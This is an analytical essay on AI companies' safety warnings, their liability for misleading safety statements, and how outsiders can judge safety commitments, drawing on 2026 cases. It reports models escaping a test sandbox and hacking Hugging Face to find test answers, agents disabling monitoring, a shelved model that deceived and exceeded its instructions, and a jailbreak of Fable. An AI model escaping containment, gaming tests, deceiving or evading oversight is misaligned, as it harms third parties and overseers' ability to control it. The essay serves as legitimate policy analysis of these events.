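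_What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (Hall et al., 2026) makes the argument more carefully, saying that licences, costly paperwork and thresholds based on computing power may favour established companies, depending on how governments design them.

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $5 million a year on testing. Pellam, with sales of $520 million, would spend about 1% of its revenue, but a rival with sales of $10 million would spend half. Pellam might welcome that law. If the law applies only to developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model, the small rival pays nothing and Pellam gains no advantage. The law could still burden a developer that trains a huge model and gives it away, because it would have no sales to cover the cost.

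California's SB 1047 was closer to the second kind, since it covered only the most expensive models. McNamee's theory also fits Amodei's essay poorly. None of the essay's three steps is a ban on open-source models, and without a ban, a slowdown among Western companies would help Chinese companies catch up.

The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, is better evidence for the capture argument. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions would do it little harm. Nvidia has an interest too, because it sells chips to people who run these models.

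Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build rival frontier models. It said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. After objections, it switched to passing such requests to an older model and telling the user. The safety reason may have been sincere, but the policy would also have hindered competitors.

### Attention to present harms

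*Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg made a similar argument while an executive at Meta, which suggests that playing down extreme risks can serve a company too.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk brings in investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues question each step. Executives are prominent in the debate, for instance, but so are academics and others who don't share their interests. And more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

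This argument also seems to conflict with the one about regulatory capture. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation, while Sacks thought it was a way to get more regulation. Both could be right if governments license frontier models strictly and ignore biased hiring software, but a critic who makes both arguments should explain how they are compatible.

The distraction argument has been the easiest of the three to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks.

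In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

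Reading five headlines in an experiment is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also leave open how institutions' agendas and research funding are affected. Legislatures have more difficulty than individuals in attending to two issues at once.

Public opinion gives a little more evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract people from more immediate issues. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans had been split evenly three ways on data centres, but that most came to oppose them in February and March 2026. Such warnings were already common by then.

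### The June 2026 export-control order

If warnings were simply good for business, they would rarely get a company into trouble. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models.

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the model's safeguards and got information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the treasury secretary, adding that he was worried about every leading company's models.

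The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. They said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company, but a source at Anthropic said it got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

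The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Officials let approved organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear why they had changed their minds.

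Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views. Sacks had already accused the company of fear-mongering, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court later found the government's actions retaliatory in a case Anthropic brought, Nolan reports, though an appeals panel upheld the label. Anthropic also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, yet only Anthropic received an order.

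There were also ordinary security reasons for the controls. The National Security Agency was pushing for controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost some trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list for access to Mythos, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Sacks denied any link with earlier disputes. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to the flaw. Officials would probably deny holding a grudge in any case. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

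Anthropic's warnings also gave officials an argument for acting, even if they had no grudge, and the evidence for this is better. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon could not call a way around its safeguards minor.

Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. That position is consistent, though any company facing a recall would prefer a slower procedure. Anthropic also said its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The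 two sides' dispute was over whether those safeguards were good enough.

The order shows that warning of danger can harm a company, but not that Anthropic expected this harm, since a publicity stunt can also go wrong. Other companies may have started saying less because of the order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that labs might become less open with the government about their models.

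### Self-interested and true

A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick wants to sell you a new one, but may well be right. The motive is a reason to ask for other evidence, though it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that Pellam's new model could help someone attack a power station, and then Pellam warns that it could. If Pellam would give this warning 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to about 27%. If Pellam is equally likely to give the warning either way, your estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall only if Pellam is more likely to give the warning when it is false, which seems unlikely.

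Events can also show whether a warning was right, whatever the motives behind it. Anthropic warned about AI hacking in April 2026, and in July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic says in its prospectus that criminals have already used AI to find software flaws and write malware for high-profile attacks. These incidents support the warnings about hacking, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction, which has to be judged on other grounds.

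### Telling a warning from a pitch

Some observations would still help to show why a company gives warnings.

| Observation | Suggests a sincere warning | Suggests a sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it supports | They would restrict the company itself | They mainly burden its rivals |
| Its own plans | It delays or limits its products | It carries on as before |
| The danger it describes | Includes faults that put buyers off | Mostly shows how powerful the product is |
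| Sales and share price | It keeps warning when this costs money | It warns only when this pays |

Anthropic backed California's SB 53 and says governments should be able to block its releases. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulation should "impose the least burden necessary". A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to ask for that, but one hoping for light rules for itself might.

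The companies' plans are mixed evidence on whether their warnings are a sales pitch. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April but released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Altman cancelled OpenAI's plan to go public in 2026, citing "everything happening with [AI] safety". A company using fear to raise its share price would presumably have gone ahead, although the cheap Chinese competition that Legum describes was another reason to wait.

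Anthropic's prospectus describes faults that would put buyers off, though it had a legal reason to do so. The company also kept issuing warnings after the June order. Amodei's September essay was more alarming than the company's April statements about Mythos, which is probably the best evidence here that the warnings are more than a sales technique.

The evidence on sales and share prices is mostly anecdotal. The rush for Mythos supports the argument that warnings work as marketing. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described Coxon's warning as a problem for the share sale, but the shares rose on their first day. A better test would compare the share price just before and after each warning, but Anthropic's shares have traded only since November.

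## Can a company be held liable for a misleading safety statement?

A company can be held liable, at least in principle. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, settled a case against Evolv, a company that sold AI-powered weapon scanners to schools. The FTC said Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

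Lawsuits over claims about how a company tests its most advanced models, or whether those models could cause a catastrophe, are newer. Several states are suing OpenAI partly over such claims, but no court seems to have ruled on one yet.

| Law | Who can sue | Must the company have meant to mislead? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general, and sometimes customers | Usually not | California, Florida and at least eight other states are suing OpenAI |
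| Federal consumer protection law | The FTC | No | The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| SB 53, California's AI safety law | California's attorney general | No, but honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt | No known penalty |
| Securities law | Investors and the US securities regulator | Not for the document used to sell new shares; otherwise investors usually have to show intent or recklessness | Anthropic has been a public company since November |

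### Puffery and factual claims

Companies are generally not liable under American law for puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over advertisements for grass seed, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a factual claim, because the reduction in mowing could be measured.

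"We take safety seriously" is usually puffery. A company with one part-time safety researcher could say it sincerely, and no test would prove it wrong.

Suppose Pellam instead publishes the sentence "Our tests run in a sealed environment under constant monitoring." That would be false if its test computers could reach a service that downloads software from the internet, or if its staff only looked through the logs each morning. Anyone with access could check both points in an afternoon, and a bank deciding whether to trust Pellam would want to know whether the statement is true.

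Whether a statement is misleading also depends on its context. If a customer asks whether anyone watches the tests and Pellam replies "We take safety seriously", the customer could reasonably take this as a yes. Pellam's lawyers could also make the second sentence vaguer, such as "We aim to test in secure environments with robust monitoring", which would reduce Pellam's legal risk but be much less useful to everyone else.

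Florida's case against OpenAI includes an example of each kind of statement. PPC Land reports that the state objects to a passage on OpenAI's website calling safety "core to our mission", which a court may well regard as puffery. The state also objects to LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. A court could test that claim by checking whether the protections exist and are always on.

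### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they had reasoned that the site might hold the answers to the test.

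Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

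OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader could easily take its statement to mean that nobody's data was affected.

Officials have also made careless statements about the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a joint demand by 15 states, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

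### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms. No court has ruled on his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI said it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, that its monitoring was robust, and that its test environments were strong enough to stop models from escaping and doing damage.

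These are the state's paraphrases, and the exact wording will matter. "Constant oversight" is close to Pellam's sentence about constant monitoring, and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI could more easily argue that "robust" was only self-praise.

The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint. If the state can prove this, it will have a clear example of a company not following its own written policy.

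The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

That gap alone does not prove deception. OpenAI may have used a broader definition when it answered the investigators, or found more cases since its last public count. The figure of 27 would be misleading if OpenAI let people believe that the list was complete. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

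The state relies on two laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. This test is close to the definition of safety washing that doesn't require intent.

The law also applies beyond advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over press releases and letters that defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI therefore can't assume that its blog posts and safety reports are exempt.

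The other claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anything connected to the internet. He could win this claim even if every statement OpenAI made was true. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld its use against companies that had promoted lead paint, while in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to an opioid maker.

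Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The combined maximum would be $400,000 for 80 violations, but $500 million if the court counted 100,000 misleading messages to Californians as separate violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson after counting misleading leaflets and other material about its pelvic implants.

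OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said most of the cases identified were low severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the Guardian and the BBC.

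OpenAI's point about other labs is relevant to the nuisance claim, since a court may ask whether OpenAI was more careless than its competitors, but it is a weak answer to the deception claim. If every lab loses control of its agents, a lab that promises constant oversight is still misleading people.

### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, Florida was the first state to sue Altman personally. Besides deception, Florida claims that ChatGPT is a defective product and a public nuisance. A defect claim is about whether the product is dangerous, so an honest warning on OpenAI's website might not defeat it.

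In October at least eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

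"Adequate" is another vague word, so the states will have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI described a particular test or safeguard that didn't exist. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans", which is a more serious charge than misleading them.

OpenAI says its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, introduced in August, has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states' evidence may all predate that version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. A court would have to consider what OpenAI claimed at each date, because safeguards added in August can't make an earlier claim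 true.

Suits like these can have large effects without a final ruling. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram.

### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if it can't show that the company meant to mislead. But under this general power it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it seeks an order, and can then ask for a penalty of more than $50,000 for each breach.

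The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

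A subpoena is a request for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company deceived anyone. But the documents could show what the companies knew when they made their claims.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the first American state law written for statements of this kind. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out, such a developer must:

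- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it
- explain any important change to the framework within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its tests for catastrophic risks and says how far outsiders took part

The duty to comply makes a company's voluntary framework binding. The company can still revise the framework, but it must follow the current version until it does.

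The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's most advanced models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks, either. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone is not enough. If Pellam's chief executive honestly believed that the test environment was sealed but had never asked anyone, the exemption probably wouldn't protect the company.

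SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager would fall outside SB 53, though consumer protection law could still cover it.

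The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, eight more weeks of testing would have cost Pellam about $110 million while a rival was launching, so the fine alone wouldn't make Pellam wait. The penalty section also covers only large developers. A smaller company with an equally advanced model is also prohibited from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for doing so.

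Legislators weakened earlier drafts of the bill to answer its opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

California doesn't seem to have collected or publicly sought a penalty under SB 53. The caption of the November complaint, which lists the main statutes behind the case, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance law instead. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own framework would fit that approach well.

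It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED reported in July that it didn't, because developers have to tell the state only about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke that deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Even if OpenAI had to report the attack, the report would have gone confidentially to a state office.

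### What changes when a company sells shares

Fraud rules cover private sales of shares too, but a company takes on much more liability when it sells to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contained an important falsehood or misleading omission. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

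Suppose Pellam sells 20 million shares at $50 each, and its S-1 says that it tests every model in a sealed environment. A month later a newspaper reveals that the environment was never sealed, and the shares fall to $35. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $15 for each, or $300 million in all, far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Pellam could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

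A company that goes public also has to report regularly to investors, and what it says about safety outside those reports can affect its share price. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although it knew of a safety problem with the flight controls. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. Its statement sounds like puffery, but Boeing made it when investors badly wanted to know whether the plane was safe.

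General statements of values are usually legally safer for a company. Shareholders sued Goldman Sachs over phrases such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business". In 2023 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a class because it thought such phrases were too generic to have kept the share price up.

A warning can also mislead investors. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that shareholders could sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. The ruling gives companies a good reason to report real incidents in their lists of risks, as Anthropic did with its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

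Securities law protects people who buy shares, not people an AI model might hurt. If a company hides a danger and its share price doesn't fall when the danger comes out, shareholders have lost nothing and have little to sue over.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

If courts punish misleading safety statements, companies may make fewer statements, including true and useful ones, because a company that never describes its tests can't easily mislead anyone about them. In environmental reporting, keeping quiet about one's goals or achievements is called "greenhushing".

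California's complaint shows why an AI company's lawyers might recommend silence. The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Boone reports that Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's recent disclosures, which are the kind researchers want companies to publish. In one, the company said its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and in the other it found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

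The evidence from other industries is real but mixed:

- After the *Kasky* ruling, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report. It settled the case in 2003 and published its next report in 2005, with a list of its suppliers' factories.
- In June 2024 Canada passed a law requiring companies to back up their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed almost everything from its website and blamed the law.
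- The climate consultancy South Pole reported in 2022 that nearly a quarter of the companies it surveyed with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them.
- Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017), in *Greenhushing*, studied 31 small tourism businesses in an English national park and found that they mentioned only 30% of their sustainability practices.

Nike and the Pathways Alliance are the best evidence that liability caused the silence, because both went quiet just after the law changed or a court extended it. But outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material was true. If the Pathways Alliance deleted claims that it couldn't support, the law worked as intended. The tourism businesses seem to have kept quiet mostly for fear of putting off their guests, so their silence is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

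There is less evidence from AI. In July, according to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls. By mid-November, according to the BBC, Google and Meta had also acknowledged attacks by their models. So companies were disclosing more while the states were suing OpenAI and the FTC was investigating, though they might have disclosed even more without the suits and the investigation. The effect of California's suit will take longer to appear.

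Requiring disclosure is the natural way to stop companies from avoiding liability by saying nothing. California's legislators gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public. Under the law, a large developer that publishes no framework can face the same maximum penalty as one that publishes a misleading statement. Its competitors have to publish too, so it isn't the only one giving its critics evidence.

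SB 53 answers only part of the objection. Companies can still stop giving frank interviews and stop publishing research that no law requires, and the good-faith exception may not reassure a cautious lawyer. They can also make their frameworks vaguer. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework but sets no particular standard for what the company must promise in it, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one.

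Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying which facts companies must report. For example, they could require every large developer to publish how many times it lost control of a model each year, using a common definition of losing control. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to give the public and the attorney general the same count.

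## How can an outsider tell a substantive commitment from public relations?

Lawsuits take years, and a statement can be mere public relations without being false. People deciding whether to work for an AI company, buy from it or regulate it have to judge its promises sooner and with less evidence than a court would have.

The economist Michael Spence described a similar problem in 1973. An employer can't see how able job applicants are, but can see who finished a difficult degree. If studying is harder for less able people, the degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

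### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose outsiders can't tell careful AI companies from careless ones. Being thought careful is worth B to either kind, in customers, recruits and goodwill from officials. A careful company would give up c1 by taking some action, and a careless one would give up c2. Outsiders can use the action to tell them apart only if c1 is at most B and c2 is more than B, so that the action is worthwhile for the careful company but not for the careless one.

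Here are some invented figures, with B at $10 million.

| Act | Cost if careful (c1) | Cost if careless (c2) | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a blog post about safety | $20,000 | $20,000 | Both |
| Running a safety advertising campaign | $5 million | $5 million | Both |
| Admitting an outside evaluator who can look anywhere | $6 million | $40 million | Only the careful company |
| Admitting an evaluator who sees only what the company selects | $3 million | $4 million | Both |
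| Stopping all training for a year | $2 billion | $2 billion | Neither |

A blog post about safety is weak evidence of commitment because it costs almost nothing, so a careless company can publish one as easily as a careful company can. An advertising campaign is expensive but no more informative, because it costs both companies about the same. A safety measure is informative when it would cost a careless company more than a careful one.

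The evaluator who can look anywhere costs a careful company $6 million in staff time, secure offices and minor embarrassments. A careless company pays the same $6 million, then loses another $34 million in delays and cancelled contracts when the evaluator finds that nobody reads the monitoring logs. Most of that difference disappears if the company can choose what the evaluator sees. So having an outside evaluator may be strong evidence of a substantive commitment or no evidence at all, depending on the terms.

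B can also change. If a company is about to sell shares and being believed becomes worth $60 million, even a careless company might accept the $40 million cost of letting the evaluator in. If B falls to $5 million, even a careful company has no reason to do so.

### Why careful and careless companies look alike

Most of the time, safety doesn't conflict with anything an AI company wants. Even careless companies hire safety researchers, stop their chatbots from insulting customers and fix faults that would lose them contracts, because doing so is profitable.

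Suppose you think Pellam is as likely to be careful as careless. A year in which safety and sales never conflict gives you no reason to change your mind, because both kinds of company would behave the same way. Then Pellam's testers find something worrying two weeks before a launch. If a careful company would delay 80% of the time and a careless one 20%, a delay should raise your estimate that Pellam is careful from 50% to 80%, and a launch on schedule should lower it to 20%.

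Such conflicts are fairly rare, and companies often settle them in private. Nobody outside Pellam heard that its head of safety had asked for two more months of testing.

### Six tests

A promise differs from the acts in the table because most of its cost comes later. A careless company that doesn't intend to keep its promise risks only what it would lose if caught. If being believed is worth $10 million and getting caught would cost $30 million, the false promise is profitable if the chance of getting caught is less than one in three.

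This suggests six tests:

1. **Could the statement be shown false?** If no evidence could ever contradict it, the chance of getting caught is zero.
2. **Who checks it?** A false statement is risky only if someone has the access, skill and motive to find out.
3. **What does it cost?** A promise to do what the company would have done anyway doesn't show that it is careful.
4. **What follows a breach?** A $1 million fine, the maximum under California's SB 53, wouldn't deter this company even if getting caught were certain.
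5. **How easily can the company change it?** A company that can rewrite a rule the week before it applies never has to break it.
6. **Does it match what the company tells legislators and investors?** If a company promises the public to delay dangerous models but tells investors that its schedule is safe, it may not expect to keep the promise.

Adding these up into a score out of six would be a mistake. A statement that fails the first test can hardly do well on the second or fourth, because nobody can check it or prove a breach.

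Many statements about the most serious risks fail the first test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before the companies have made claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. For instance, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. A company may therefore fail the first test partly because the science is immature.

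### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. As Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

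OpenAI gave up the launch of a product it had called state of the art, and gave safety as the reason. That looks like a costly signal, but there are other possible explanations:

- **The model was a bad product.** Few businesses want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too.
- **OpenAI particularly needed to look careful.** President Trump published the White House accord the next day, and METR's president gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack the day after that.
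- **The sacrifice was small.** OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The first explanation is the strongest, because deception is both a safety problem and a fault that customers would notice. The timing is only suggestive, since something relevant to AI safety was happening almost every week that autumn. A successor came quickly, so OpenAI didn't lose much time, but in September it couldn't have been sure how long a better model would take.

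The decision is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that obeyed every instruction and pleased customers but was also very good at designing viruses. OpenAI could make the decision more informative by publishing both models' scores and the limit for deception it had set before the tests.

OpenAI says it also paused certain frontier training for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face attack, to improve isolation and monitoring. It says it held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

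Any company might repair its test environment after an accident like that, but pausing puts it at a disadvantage if a rival carries on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. But Cotra wrote in late September that both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety. Both were preparing to sell shares when OpenAI announced its pause, so they may have had more to gain than usual from looking careful.

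### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons was probably more expensive. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. That business was potentially worth far more than the contract.

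Commercial motives could partly explain Anthropic's refusal. Agreeing would have angered many of its researchers, who are hard to replace. The refusal was also popular with the public, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days. Amodei also argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so by refusing, Anthropic avoided blame if such a weapon malfunctioned.

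Anthropic may also have expected the Pentagon to compromise, and a sacrifice is evidence of a company's priorities only if the company saw it coming. But after the designation, Anthropic knew roughly what it would lose by keeping the two limits, and it went to court instead of dropping them. It still hadn't dropped them when an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A miscalculation could explain Anthropic's position in February, but it doesn't explain well why the company kept that position for the next seven months.

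The dispute is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about those two uses, but weaker evidence about anything else. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in the same month as the designation, so a company can defend one limit at great expense while giving up another.

The two limits are also narrower than some admirers may assume. According to Amodei, even using Claude in the strike on the Iranian school wouldn't have crossed them.

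### Letting evaluators into the building

Both of these cases depended on an unusual conflict becoming public. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, might see conflicts that stay private.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo argues that this couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. While only the company's staff are using a misaligned model, it might, for example, sabotage its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

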